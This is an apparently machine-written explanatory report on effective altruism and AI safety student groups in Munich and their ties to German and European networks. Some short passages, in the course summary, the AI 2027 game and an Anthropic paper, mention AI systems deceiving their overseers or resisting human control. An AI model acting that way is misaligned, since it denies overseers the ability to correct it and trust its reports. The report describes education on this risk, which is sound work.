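# Effective altruism and AI safety student groups in Munich

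## What is EA Munich, and how is it tied to TUM and LMU?

Effective Altruism Munich (EA Munich) is a volunteer group of working professionals and students in Munich, Germany. Most of the students come from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU). Members meet to discuss effective altruism and introduce other people to it. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and philosophy that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its followers work on causes such as global poverty, animal welfare, pandemics and the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and EA Munich covers all of them. A separate small group, Munich AI Alignment, dealt only with AI.

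AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially very capable future ones. AI alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Alignment alone does not make AI safe, because a system that breaks into a hospital's network as its designers intended is aligned but still dangerous. Field-building means recruiting, teaching and connecting people so that more of them work on a problem such as AI safety. Student groups' work on AI is mostly field-building, since a weekly reading group rarely produces research.

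### Why EA groups took up AI risk

Effective altruists try to compare causes rather than start from a favourite. They usually ask how much harm a problem does, how many people already work on it and whether more effort would help. They think the comparison is worthwhile because the differences are so large. In an invitation to newcomers, the EA Munich organiser Emmanuel Chaves wrote that independent evaluations often find that charities differ in impact by a factor of 10 to 100.

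AI risk does well in such a comparison, at least on paper. A very capable AI system that pursued the wrong goals might do irreversible damage. If a research programme lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save eight million lives in expectation. The number is higher if people not yet born are included, as many effective altruists believe they should be, a view called longtermism. In the mid-2010s, when EA Munich started, very few researchers worked full time on the problem, so one more person could hope to make a difference.

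The weak spot is the guess of a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody can test it in a trial, as doctors can test a vitamin supplement, and a small change in the guess changes the answer by millions of lives. For this reason, a good part of the movement has stayed with global health or animal welfare. The idea was also hard to present to outsiders. Larks recalled in *Avoiding Munich's Mistakes* (2020), an essay on the movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, that effective altruists needed many years to find a respectable-sounding way to pitch longtermist ideas.

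Student groups became part of effective altruism through its focus on careers. A working life lasts about 80,000 hours, and Chaves told newcomers that for many people the choice of career matters more than the choice of charity. A computer science student who has not yet chosen a job is therefore an obvious recruit for AI safety. Chaves gave two examples of what students and professionals from Munich went on to do, and both involve AI. Matt Putz works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which funds work on risks from advanced AI alongside global health and farm animal welfare. Carla Zoe Cremer, a doctoral student at Oxford, co-wrote prizewinning work on early warning signs for the governance of AI.

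### Founding and membership

EA Munich has published more than one founding date. On Meetup, a website for organising local gatherings, it dates its start to October 2015. *Effektiver Altruismus München*, its EA Forum profile, gives 2016. In a public statement of August 2020, EA Munich (2020) gave autumn 2015. October 2015 is probably right, since it is the most exact date and fits the 2020 statement. The 2016 date may be a loose recollection.

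Both profiles describe EA Munich as a group of students, mainly from LMU and TUM, and professionals from different backgrounds. Eight volunteers ran it in 2020. People join by filling in a sign-up form, which adds them to the newsletter and the group's Slack chat. Most events require no further commitment.

### Talks, dinners and courses

EA Munich's calendar follows the university year. The group holds introductory talks twice a year, and it opened the 2023 summer semester with one on 27 April. The organisers advertised it to university students and anyone else interested (*Intro Event +Socialising*, 2023). Another invitation offered the same short talk in English and German in parallel, and listed AI safety and pandemic preparedness alongside disease, animal suffering and climate change.

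A recent example is the evening of 23 April at StudiTUM, a TUM student building at Gabelsbergerstraße 43. The invitation gives no year, but people were still signing up in spring 2026. Chaves invited students, professionals and anyone else to a presentation on the fundamentals of effective altruism, followed by socialising over vegan pizza. On the EA Forum, ten people, including at least one organiser, marked themselves as going. The organisers used vitamin A to explain the movement's way of thinking. By their figures, a lack of it contributes to the deaths of roughly 100,000 children a year, and a supplement costs about a dollar to make. They listed dangerous technologies last among their causes, so a student who came to hear about AI would have heard about global health first.

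Ten is a low figure for these evenings, and it leaves out anyone who signed up elsewhere or came without signing up. The organisers capped an undated *Introduction to Effective Altruism* at 25 people and filled every place, with five registrations coming through Meetup. That evening had a 45-minute talk, 15 minutes of questions and then 90 minutes of small-group discussion. The organisers asked regulars to bring a friend who might be curious.

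Between the introductory talks, the group holds dinners, often with a set reading. One in spring 2026 took place at Bellevue di Monaco, a cultural centre at Müllerstraße 2. The reading was *If wild animal welfare is intractable, everything is*, a blog post on whether people can do anything useful for wild animals. The host warned that it was harder than the earlier readings and offered to summarise it briefly during the evening. EA Munich listed eight sign-ups for the dinner in April and seven in May.

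Earlier dinners took place a few doors along the same street, at a venue with the name Teamwork, where the guests cooked together before they talked. The subjects vary a good deal:

- On 25 March 2025 the guests discussed *The future of European security* (2025), including whether effective altruists should argue for military deterrence at all or put their effort into diplomacy. The suggested reading included a new white paper from the European Commission.
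- On 25 September 2025 the subject was guilt as a motive for doing good, with a series of posts on "replacing guilt" as the reading, as hill (2025), in *Community Dinner*, announced.
- A *Community Dinner* on climate change, on a Friday 16 August that fits 2024, had room for 20 people and required no prior knowledge.

None of these three dinners was about AI. The group's Meetup page does list some AI-themed events, such as a spring 2026 meetup for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose programme included research by the AI company Anthropic.

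The group runs workshops and fellowships for people who want more than an evening. A fellowship here is a discussion course of several weeks with a fixed cohort, and is usually unpaid. Chaves suggested the introductory fellowship as the next step for newcomers who could not attend the talk. EA Munich also raises money for charities and has started a speaker series, which opened with a former co-director of EA Germany talking about career changes. The plan was 20 minutes of introduction and talk, 40 minutes of questions and an hour of socialising.

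The total number of events is uncertain because the group's two public counters differ. Meetup showed 102 past events in both April and May 2026. The EA Forum showed 114 in December 2025, 97 in May 2026 and, on EA Munich's profile, 114 again in November 2026. A running total of past events should not fall, so the Forum figure must partly reflect how the site stores or displays them. The organisers advertise some events on both sites, so adding the two totals would count those events twice. A fair estimate is roughly a hundred events since 2015, or about ten a year.

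### City group or university group?

EA Munich is a city group with official standing at TUM. The EA Forum lists it under "City", its members include professionals, and many of its events take place off campus. In April 2026, TUM's directory of more than 200 student clubs included it as Effective Altruism Munich. No club in that directory has AI safety in its name. The closest are TUM.ai, whose members take workshops and do AI projects with companies, and the TUM Social AI Club, which builds AI tools with non-profit organisations.

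The university runs the directory, but students' elected representatives can also recognize groups by accrediting them. In May 2024, EA Munich was on TUM Student Representation's list of accredited groups, *Student Groups*, with a two-sentence description of itself. The same description was still on the list in September 2025.

As of August 2026, TUM Student Representation's *Accreditation* requires an accredited group to be non-profit and have at least five members enrolled at TUM. The group must also present itself to the student council, take part in at least one outward-facing event each semester, and submit a report to the council every September. A group that misses the report deadline usually loses its status. If the five-member rule already applied in 2025, EA Munich had at least five TUM students then. That minimum is low, but it is firmer than any number in the group's own descriptions.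 The rules also bar groups that explicitly promote an ideology, so the council has evidently not classed effective altruism as one.

In return, a group may use the label "Accredited at TUM" and apply for special rights to rooms in the StudiTUM buildings, one of which hosted the April evening. Accreditation itself brings no money. The group doesn't have to become a TUM-only club or a registered association, since the council accepts local branches of larger organisations and groups with no legal form.

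There is no comparable record of EA Munich at LMU. LMU Munich's *Student groups* did not list it in March 2026, although it listed other groups that recruit across the city's universities, including Enactus Munich and the Munich Animal Rights Club. The omission is weak evidence, because the university presents the page as a selection and LMU's student representation keeps its own list. LMU students clearly attend, since the group names them first when it describes its student members. It is unclear whether the group has any formal recognition at LMU.

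### The cancelled talk by Robin Hanson

The group's best-documented decision was to cancel a talk by the American economist Robin Hanson in August 2020. Hanson had spoken at effective altruism conferences and, as Larks pointed out, had written about AI before most effective altruists took up the subject.

The organisers invited him in mid-July to speak online about reforming tort law, the law of compensation for harm, and expected 25 to 30 people. On 4 August, while advertising the talk to other institutions, they learned of his writing on rape and on the "redistribution" of sex, and of the criticism it had drawn. They asked for advice from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an international organisation that supports local EA groups, and CEA staff replied that either holding or cancelling the talk could be reasonable. The organisers then voted six to one to cancel, with one neutral.

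In their statement they gave several reasons, though they said they disagreed about how strong these were. They feared that people would connect Hanson's remarks with effective altruism, which mattered because the group regularly introduces newcomers to it. They doubted that they could moderate the evening well. Some of the remarks also troubled them, because they seemed likely to feed hostility to women. They admitted that they had no clear method for vetting speakers before inviting them, and that they had not told Hanson and the expected audience what was happening early or openly enough.

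Larks called the cancellation a "heckler's veto" and said it set a precedent that would encourage people to take offence faster. Larks also thought the standard was inconsistent, since the group had hosted a talk on psychedelic drugs a month before. However, Larks blamed CEA's advice more than the volunteers. A CEA employee, writing in a personal capacity, defended the group in *Some thoughts on the EA Munich // Robin Hanson incident*. The employee argued that a small group has good reason not to host a speaker most of its members do not want, and that eight volunteers had to agree on a public explanation in a hurry.

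One participant in a later debrief with the organisers reported that fear of disruption had influenced them more than Hanson's views had. Protesters had disrupted events with the philosopher Peter Singer, and the organisers worried that the same would happen at theirs. Those who spoke at the debrief said they would have liked to hear Hanson. One organiser agreed with this account and recalled that a possible partner had refused to work with the group if it hosted him. However, the organisers said at the debrief that a threat to end an affiliation had not played a large part in the vote.

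So the critics were largely right about the motive, because the organisers were reacting to what outsiders might do. The defence is that volunteers who doubted they could handle a hostile evening had every right not to hold the event.

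## What AI safety courses, reading groups and hackathons has Munich had?

Munich students have had a few AI safety reading groups and events, but there is no record of an introductory AI safety course in the city. Munich AI Alignment, the only local group focused solely on AI safety, was inactive by March 2026. Private individuals, small meetup groups and an outside research centre organised most of the other reading groups and events.

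### Munich AI Alignment

On the EA Forum, Munich AI Alignment (MAIA) describes itself as a hub for research, coworking and reading on AI safety and alignment. The forum classifies both MAIA and EA Munich as city groups. MAIA's profile has no founders' names, founding date or mention of TUM or LMU, and there is no public record of a specific meeting, talk or paper by the group. MIT AI Alignment, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the same abbreviation, so mentions of "MAIA" elsewhere may refer to that group.

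The clearest evidence about Munich AI Alignment's status comes from AISafety.com, a website that collects resources for people who want to work in AI safety. On 30 March 2026, its *Communities* directory listed the organisation as a local group with a Discord server and the activity level "Inactive". Most other groups in the directory were rated between "Semi-active" and "Very active".

That label deserves some trust because Bryce Robertson of AISafety.com said the team planned to go through all the communities every three months, and might also ask organisers for updates every six. It doesn't show when the group stopped or whether a few members kept meeting privately. One reader, commenting on plex's *AISafety.community*, an earlier list of such communities, counted about 40 university groups and said most had no public online presence.

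As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a revival, or of a successor at TUM or LMU. The closest to a new group is PauseAI Munich (2026), which announced its first meetup on 18 May 2026. PauseAI is an activist movement that wants governments to be able to halt the development of the most powerful AI. The Munich organisers planned a short presentation, a discussion and a workshop, in German and for a general audience. They mentioned no link to either university, and a campaign group would not replace a reading and research group.

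Teamwork Munich, a coworking and event space near Sendlinger Tor, opened in April 2024 for people inspired by effective altruism and AI safety. It had three desks and room for 20 people at evening events. It was privately funded, and the hosts expected to charge no rent until at least the end of 2024. Eighteen people came to its six-month anniversary party. Munich AI Alignment, which called itself a coworking hub, may well have used the space, but there is no public record of this.

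### How an AGI Safety Fundamentals course works

New AI safety groups often begin with a reading course. For several years they usually chose AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introduction with weekly readings and small discussion groups. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

EA Cambridge, an EA group in England, developed the course in 2021. Richard Ngo, an AI governance researcher, designed the curriculum. *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* (Ngo, 2021) reports that the latest online round at the time had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators from around the world.

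Each week, participants spent roughly one to two hours reading the set texts on their own and did one of two exercises. They then met for an hour and a half in groups of four to six, with a facilitator leading the discussion. The organisers grouped people by how much they already knew about machine learning. Facilitating took two to three hours a week, and EA Cambridge paid $1,000 for it in the round that began in January 2022. Beginners could start with an extra week, which had a lecture on machine learning and some group exercises instead of the discussion.

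The 2021 version went as follows:

- **Week 1** was about what AGI would be and when it might arrive. One reading was *The Bitter Lesson*, in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that general methods that use a lot of computing power end up beating methods built on human expertise.
- **Week 2** was about how an AI system could end up with the wrong goals. Designers may reward the wrong thing, which is a failure of outer alignment. They may also reward the right thing and still get a system that has learned to pursue something else, which is a failure of inner alignment.
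- **Week 3** covered how such systems might cause a catastrophe, for instance by deceiving the people who oversee them, and gave an overview of possible solutions.
- **Week 4** introduced ways to train AI on human data. A system can imitate people, learn from their ratings of its behaviour, or infer what they want from what they do.
- **Week 5** asked how people could supervise work too difficult for them to judge directly. One proposal splits the work into smaller pieces that a person can check, and another has AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.
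- **Week 6** covered interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, and attempts at a mathematical theory of how an AI system relates to its environment.
- **Week 7** was about AI governance, including how states and companies might avoid failures of cooperation.
- **Week 8** came about a month later, when participants presented a project of their own.

The first half of the course therefore argues that there is a problem, and newcomers need to be able to challenge that argument. One participant from the first round complained that the revised week 2 readings assumed AGI would have large-scale goals. The participant had assumed this too, until the earlier version of the course showed that it was an open question. Ngo agreed that the point was important and changed a reading. Much of the argument for catastrophe depends on AGI having such goals, because a system without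 them has much less reason to resist human control.

The course spread easily because it used existing texts. In November 2021, the organiser of RAISE, an earlier attempt at an AI safety course, wrote that RAISE had tried to create its own material. Reusing other people's material, the organiser wrote, made the job "orders of magnitude easier". To run the course, a local group needs an application form, a room and a facilitator who has done the reading.

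BlueDot Impact took over EA Cambridge's courses, and newer curricula have replaced the 2021 readings. AI Safety Collab, a shared course for local groups that began in Germany, kept the eight-week length in its summer 2025 round and made a four-week project optional. Its technical track used the AI Safety Atlas textbook, and its governance track used BlueDot's material. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) also lasts eight weeks but sets no work outside the meetings. It covers evidence for misalignment and forecasts based on how long a task AI can complete. The 2021 course relied more on theoretical arguments and on a forecast that compared neural networks with the human brain.

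### Has Munich had a course of its own?

There is no record of a Munich cohort of AGI Safety Fundamentals or its successors, though one may have met. AIS Collab Germany counted two to four in-person groups in winter 2023 and one in summer 2024 in a report on the German rounds of AI Safety Collab, but did not name their cities. For the 2025 round, which was open to people worldwide, the report lists participant numbers for a selection of cities, including 12 for Berlin and four for Oslo, but Munich is not among them. Anyone in Munich could have joined one of the online groups.

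The Munich-organised course closest to AI safety was an online Longtermism Fellowship of eight or nine weeks. EA Munich took applications for it, probably in autumn 2022, since the syllabus included a book published that August. It was based on a graduate course at LMU, and Bill D'Alessandro, then a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy there, was to teach it. Participants had to set aside an hour for reading and 90 minutes for discussion each week.

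Only the fourth week was about AI. The readings were two chapters from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, on whether very capable AI would lead to disaster by default and how people might control it. Other weeks dealt with the value of future lives and how far anyone can predict the distant effects of an action. A student would have learned the philosophical reasons to care about AI risk but very little about how researchers try to reduce it.

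The week 8 reading was an attack on longtermism by Phil Torres. One commenter objected that it was dishonest and poorly argued. The organisers agreed that it was partly unfair, but kept it because it was probably the best-known criticism and brought many objections together in one place.

### Why start a separate AI safety group?

EA Munich could have offered an AI safety course itself, as EA Cambridge did, but in 2022 some EA organisers were urging students to set up AI safety groups under their own name. They argued mainly that this would help recruitment, because "effective altruism" sounds unrelated to computers to a typical computer science student. Reading courses on AI safety had attracted dozens of participants at several universities, including many whom a general EA programme would not have reached. Some came mainly to learn about deep learning, the technique behind modern AI.

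Supporters of the idea also thought too few university groups worked on AI safety. In 2022 they knew of more than 80 EA university groups but at first only 16 that did much on AI safety, none of them in Germany. By November they had raised their estimate from 16 to about 30.

They admitted that a badly run group could give students a poor impression of AI safety or get them excited about building AGI faster. They also advised leaving "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of the publicity to look more mainstream. This seems unwise, because a student who signs up to learn about deep learning and spends the first week on AGI may reasonably feel misled.

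The recruitment argument for a separate AI safety group fits Munich fairly well, since students who care only about AI have to listen to much else at EA Munich's introductory talks. But a second group needs its own organisers, and EA Munich had just eight in 2020. Students also graduate and move away. SAIGE, a national AI safety initiative that started in January 2026, calls student initiatives "volatile", and Munich AI Alignment is an example. Because the city has few volunteers, an AI safety course run within EA Munich and advertised to computer science students under its own name looks safer than a separate group.

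### Reading groups and a tabletop exercise

On 23 September 2025, hilll (2025), in *Munich, Bavaria "If Anyone Builds It" reading group*, invited people to discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which had come out a week earlier. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like current methods, it will kill everyone. The listing gives the date and time as 28 January 2026, four months after the invitation, at 8:00 GMT. That is probably a placeholder, because hilll asked people to write in for the exact time. It is unknown how many people came or whether they met more than once.

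The address was Müllerstraße 35. This was probably Teamwork Munich, as EA Munich has listed an event at "Teamwork" on the same street.

The München AI Future Scenarios Meetup scheduled a tabletop exercise at the same address in 2025. The game comes from *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of how a race to build superhuman AI might unfold. Players play people and institutions that would shape such a race. The organisers' examples included Sam Altman of OpenAI, the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, Elon Musk, the US National Security Agency and *The New York Times*. They limited the game to 20 players.

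The game starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI system that programs better than any human. China has stolen the system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and can run its own copy. The game begins at this point because *AI 2027* treats it as the last one at which its forecast is anywhere near robust. Each turn lasts about ten minutes and represents one month, so a year takes about two hours.

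Most games end with superintelligence, and the AI does what people intended in some of them but not others. Governments sometimes leave the leading company in charge. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a world war. Players can see how fear of a rival pushes each side to take risks, but they learn little about how to align an AI system. The results are not evidence about the future, because players make them up within a scenario that already assumes rapid progress.

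The organisers advertised the evening as the first game of its kind in Europe. They welcomed beginners and promised guest speakers and workshops on AI's effects on society, ethics and employment, but the game was the only upcoming event listed on their page.

An online Meetup group for reading AI safety papers met more regularly, every other week on Zoom. Members read a paper on their own beforehand and heard a short summary before discussing it. The papers covered technical research, governance and AI's wider effects on society. People of any background could join, but the organisers kept a waiting list so that the group stayed small enough for good discussion. They said they might add in-person meetings in Munich if enough people were interested and they found a room, but there is no record of any.

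In spring 2026, EA Munich listed an Astral Codex Ten meetup with an hour set aside for an Anthropic paper. The paper describes patterns inside the language model Claude that resemble emotions, and shows that adjusting them can make the model more or less deceptive. The rest of the day was for brunch, an estimation game and dinner.

The startup Mingabyte has held at least two networking evenings in Munich titled "AI Safety". These were company events for engineers, but their subject overlapped with the volunteer groups'. A guest speaker was scheduled to talk at the second one about safety cases for the most advanced AI systems. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use.

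### Hackathons

The best-documented Munich hackathon on a related subject took place at TUM on 20 and 21 March 2026. The CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a research centre in Saarland, organised it as the fourth regional round of a European championship in cybersecurity and AI. Bernd Finkbeiner, who is affiliated with TUM and CISPA, hosted it. No student AI safety group appears among the organisers.

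Bachelor's and master's students competed in teams of up to four. Richter (2026) reported for CISPA in *Coding in Munich This Spring* that they had 24 hours to solve three problems taken from current research, on topics such as robustness. Robustness is how well a model copes with unusual or hostile inputs. A leaderboard ranked their solutions through the night. In the morning, every team member had to go on stage and answer the jury's questions. Three teams qualified for the final in July.

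Professor Stephan Günnemann of TUM gave a talk on making models reliable, and Professor Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto gave one on dataset inference, a way to find out whether a developer trained a language model on a particular dataset. Some of this is useful for AI safety, since a model that an attacker can easily manipulate is dangerous whatever its designers intended. But a student could have done well without considering whether a very capable system might pursue goals of its own, which is the main worry in an AGI Safety Fundamentals course.

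Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, regularly runs AI safety hackathons called Apart Sprints. Participants share a Discord server that AISafety.com rated "Very active" in March 2026. SAIGE planned to organise hackathons with Apart and hoped to hold two in person if it could raise the money.

### Groups that build AI

The student club TUM.ai and the Munich AGI meetup are easy to mistake for AI safety groups. At *Get-to-Know TUM.ai @ TUM*, a recruiting session on the TUM campus, TUM.ai advertised its work with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and its research projects with MIT and Harvard. The Munich AGI meetup brings together hobbyists, researchers and people from industry over free pizza and beer to discuss how to make AI more capable and general. Its organisers allow social and political questions but say they are not the main focus. Both communities attract the technically minded people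 an AI safety group would want to recruit.

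## How are the Munich groups linked to AI safety networks in Germany and Europe?

EA Munich has a documented link to EA Germany, the national effective altruism organisation, largely through one of EA Munich's organisers. No public record connects EA Munich or Munich AI Alignment to the three AI safety networks they could most easily have joined: AI Safety Collab, the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) and Safe AI Germany (SAIGE). These networks do much of their work online, so a student in Munich can take part without a local group.

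### EA Germany

Patrick Gruban joined EA Munich's organising team in 2020 and became co-director of EA Germany in November 2022. He kept organising in Munich while he held the national post, and invited members to a family picnic in July 2024. He left the post after 2024. As of March 2026 he was chief operating officer of Successif, which helps people move into AI safety careers, and still described himself as an EA Munich organiser. He has also written that he leads Successif, so his title may have changed. EA Munich announced a *Speaker Series* talk by him on common mistakes in choosing a career.

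EA Germany is the umbrella organisation for the country's effective altruists. *EA Germany's 2024 report, 2025 strategy and funding* (Tegeler and Gruban, 2024) describes the German community as the third largest in the world and the largest in continental Europe. When Gruban and his co-director took over, EA Germany had about 50 volunteer organisers in 25 local and university groups. It has since run an introductory programme, a career programme, retreats for organisers and a conference in Berlin. EA Munich sends newcomers to EA Germany's website for further reading.

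EA Germany planned to do less for local groups from 2025. Under its strategy for that year, it would hand over its retreats and regular calls for organisers to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA would also run the introductory programme, while EA Germany would advertise it and help participants in Germany meet in person.

When a reader asked whether CEA's support scheme was only for university groups, EA Germany replied that it focused on them, although CEA had tried one round with city groups, and that most German groups were a mixture of the two. EA Germany promised to keep calling any group that did not qualify. EA Munich is one of the mixed groups. Jacob, one of its organisers, wrote that it began as a group for professionals and had since registered at both TUM and LMU. His remark is the only evidence of a registration at LMU. It also suggests that EA Munich could reasonably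 have sought CEA's university support, but there is no record of what help it received.

EA Germany, the national organisation, still offers ways to meet people from other cities. It planned a retreat for 30 to 40 people in August 2026, open to local organisers and anyone who already knew the basics of effective altruism. It is unknown whether anyone from Munich went.

### The live Q&A with an OpenAI researcher

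On 8 May 2024, groups at several German universities gathered to watch an online question-and-answer session with Jan Hendrik Kirchner, then a researcher at OpenAI. Kirchner had co-written a paper on weak-to-strong generalization that tested whether a weaker AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The evening began with a 25-minute introduction to AI safety, followed by 45 minutes with Kirchner.

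A Munich screening of the live Q&A is possible but unconfirmed. The student government at RWTH Aachen University advertised a lecture hall there in *Live Q&A with OpenAI researcher Jan Kirchner*, and another group invited people to watch from a café at Ulm University in *Live Q&A on AI and the Future of Humanity*. The general invitation mentioned several campuses, but only people who registered received the exact location, by email. Anyone in Munich could also have watched online.

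### How AI Safety Collab divides the work

AI Safety Collab would have been the easiest way for EA Munich to offer an AI safety course, because a central team does most of the administration for all the participating groups and each group looks after its own city.

On 19 December 2025, Lili and Dennis invited local groups to sign up by 28 December for the next round of AI Safety Collab, a course run by ENAIS (*AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter*, 2025). The central team would process applications, arrange the timetable, train facilitators and supply publicity templates. Local organisers would advertise the course, look for facilitators and keep in touch with keen participants afterwards, and could also hold in-person meetups. ENAIS expected the local organisers' work to take two to ten hours a week until applications closed on 14 January, and at most three hours a week once the course began. It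 had no money to pay facilitators.

AI Safety Collab explained to organisers that local groups had a little more to do in summer 2025 because each made its own copy of the application form.

The winter 2026 course ran from 26 January to 1 March, with an orientation week and then four weeks of discussion in groups of five to ten. The previous summer's course had lasted eight weeks. A shorter course gives people less time to drop out. In winter 2023, weekly attendance fell from about 90% to about 40% by the eighth week. To reduce dropout, AIS Collab Germany had instead recommended compulsory exercises, a final test and a compulsory project.

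The dates were awkward for students in Munich because German universities finish their winter lectures in February and then hold exams. SAIGE later considered working with AI Safety Collab to offer an introductory course that would fit the German semester.

There is no record of EA Munich or Munich AI Alignment signing up for any round, though individuals in the city could apply directly.

### What the course results show

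| Round | Applicants | Active participants | Completions | Completions as a share of active participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023 | 118 | 63 | 30 | 48% |
| Summer 2024 | 83 | 60 | 38 | 63% |
| Spring 2025 | 372 | 236 | No figure | No figure |

In the 2023 and 2024 rounds, "active" meant that a person had attended at least one session. In 2025 it meant that the organisers had assigned them to a group, so some of the 236 may never have attended. This difference matters because 55 of the 118 applicants in winter 2023 attended no sessions. AIS Collab Germany described the growth from 2024 to 2025 as roughly fivefold, but applications rose about 4.5-fold and active participants about fourfold.

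When AI Safety Collab recruited local groups for summer 2025, it advertised a 63% completion rate from "previous iterations". That figure matches the summer 2024 round alone. The combined rate for the 2023 and 2024 rounds is 55%, or 34% of everyone who applied. Participants could complete the course without attending every week. In summer 2024, attendance fell to about 48% by the end, but 63% of active participants completed the course.

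The evidence about careers is much weaker than these head counts. AIS Collab Germany reported that around 25% of the summer 2024 participants planned to explore a career related to AI safety. But only about eight of the 60 active participants answered the survey, so the figure represents about two people. Even if the eight were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 65%. The sample was probably not random, since people who liked the course are more likely to answer a survey about it.

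The winter 2023 survey is slightly better. About 18 of 63 people answered, so its 25% figure represents four or five people. The organisers called the results indicative and recommended another survey three months after each course. That would help because acting on a career plan is much harder than announcing one at the end of a course.

The two rounds still produced 68 completions, at nine or ten hours of organisational effort each. That is a reasonable amount of work for a group with few volunteers to put into an introduction to the subject, whatever the participants do next.

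### ENAIS

ENAIS connects AI safety researchers and community organisers in Europe with events and opportunities near them. In March 2026 the *Communities* directory rated it "Active" and listed a Slack workspace for it. ENAIS has worked with a national network in the Netherlands, and one of its former directors advises SAIGE, the German network.

Neither Munich group appears in any public record of ENAIS's work. The city's clearest tie to an international AI safety organisation is PauseAI Munich, a local group of the PauseAI movement.

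### SAIGE's plan for Germany

Jessica Pu Wang started SAIGE in January 2026. According to Foresight Institute's fellow profile, *Jessica Pu Wang*, she is a mathematician at RWTH Aachen and had already helped with AI Safety Collab. She thinks Germany wastes a great deal of talent. It has about 300,000 students a year in science and technical subjects, and 35% of its master's degrees are in those fields, compared with an EU average of 25%. But according to SAIGE, almost none of the best graduates go into AI safety, and most take ordinary industry jobs, often because they have never heard of the field.

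SAIGE thinks student groups cannot fix this alone because they come and go. A local organiser who supported its funding application added that reading groups seldom introduce members to people who could change their careers, and that university groups do not appeal to everyone. SAIGE therefore wanted to offer mentors, career advice and events nationally, and to take over some of local organisers' administrative work.

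The argument fits well in Munich, where the one specialist group is inactive. But a national organisation can also be fragile. In March 2026 Wang was paying for all of SAIGE's work herself, and its funding application listed her burnout as a risk to the whole project. She was its only full-time staff member for the first six months.

#### The incubator

SAIGE's main programme is a three-month online incubator for research projects, which it adapted from one at AI Safety Saarland. It is meant for students and professionals in cities without their own AI safety group, and Munich appears to have been such a city in 2026.

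For the spring 2026 round, SAIGE received 69 "mentorship applications" and accepted 22, or 32%. These probably came from people who wanted to mentor a project, because SAIGE had put out a call for mentors and its advisers reviewed the proposals. If so, the 32% does not measure a student's chances of getting in.

#### Money and hackathons

SAIGE began with its cheaper plans, which were the incubator, online events, career advice for professionals and basic help for local groups. It needed funding before it could run retreats, a national conference day and in-person hackathons with Apart Research.

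It looked for some of that money on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects. At Wang's request, Manifund cut the campaign's fundraising minimum from $50,000 to $5,000, and two donors described their gifts as small. SAIGE's position had improved a little by about October 2026, when it had a second full-time employee. There is no record of an in-person hackathon in Munich.

#### Where SAIGE has been active

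On 15 March 2026, SAIGE reported helping new groups in Frankfurt, Bonn and Nuremberg. A few weeks earlier, its list had Kassel instead of Nuremberg. In late January, Wang had spent a weekend with organisers from Aachen and Saarland, and she hoped to do the same with Tübingen, Berlin and Kassel. None of these plans included Munich. The nearest of these cities to Munich is Nuremberg, about an hour away by fast train.

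People in Munich could join the online events. SAIGE and BlueDot Impact held the launch on Zoom on 4 March, and nearly 300 people registered. BlueDot Impact's *Launch* lists 15 minutes on SAIGE and half an hour of small-group conversation. SAIGE has also held in-person events, including a talk in Berlin on 28 April about what new AI safety researchers need.

SAIGE's plans since June have been larger. In its funding request, *2026 European Frontier AI Safety Day*, Wang described a policy conference for about 230 people, co-hosted by the Foresight Institute. The programme would include a panel on European AI security institutes, a topical subject because Germany had announced its own on 9 June. BlueDot Impact and the Global Technology Risk Foundation had already given money, but the request itself had attracted no bids, and it is not evidence that the conference took place. SAIGE also plans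 a residential fellowship in Berlin.

The closest thing to a link between SAIGE and EA Munich is Successif, which employs EA Munich organiser Gruban and runs career workshops with SAIGE. The first workshop was due on 11 March 2026. EA Munich is not itself part of this partnership.

### How Munich compares with other German cities

Munich looks weak beside several smaller cities. The *Communities* directory gave these ratings on 30 March 2026:

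| Group | Activity level | Description |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Berlin | Very active | Talks and meetups, usually monthly, with occasional hackathons and retreats |
| AI Safety Aachen | Very active | Student-led group at RWTH Aachen |
| AI Safety Tübingen | Very active | Student-led talks and a reading group |
| AI Safety Saarland | Active | Education, research and exchange between disciplines |
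| AI Safety Würzburg | Inactive | Student-led group |
| Munich AI Alignment | Inactive | Research, coworking and reading |

The difference between "Active" and "Very active" means little. The directory also called Frankfurt's group "Very active" two weeks after SAIGE had described it as still being set up. Frankfurt's first evening, *AI Safety Meetup (for professionals, researchers, students and curious minds)*, was an informal discussion in a café for people who might never have met. Saarland received a lower rating than Frankfurt, even though its founder had organised a talk with Anthropic for more than 300 people and SAIGE had copied the group's incubator. The distinction between active and inactive groups is more useful, but the ratings cover only specialist groups, so EA Munich's occasional evenings on AI don't count towards Munich's rating.

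AI Safety Berlin recorded 206 attendees at its event *Getting European AI Right*, an evening with two people who co-wrote a scenario about Europe's decline by 2031. No Munich volunteer group is known to have held an AI safety event nearly that large.

Aachen and Tübingen are far smaller than Munich, so a shortage of students cannot explain the gap. Support for organisers may partly explain it. The founder of AI Safety Aachen received a grant from Pathfinder, a programme for people who run such groups, and earlier a community-building grant from the funder now called Coefficient Giving. The founder of AI Safety Saarland is a Pathfinder mentor. Two cases are too few to prove this, and nobody has published whether Munich AI Alignment ever applied for similar help.

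### University research in Munich

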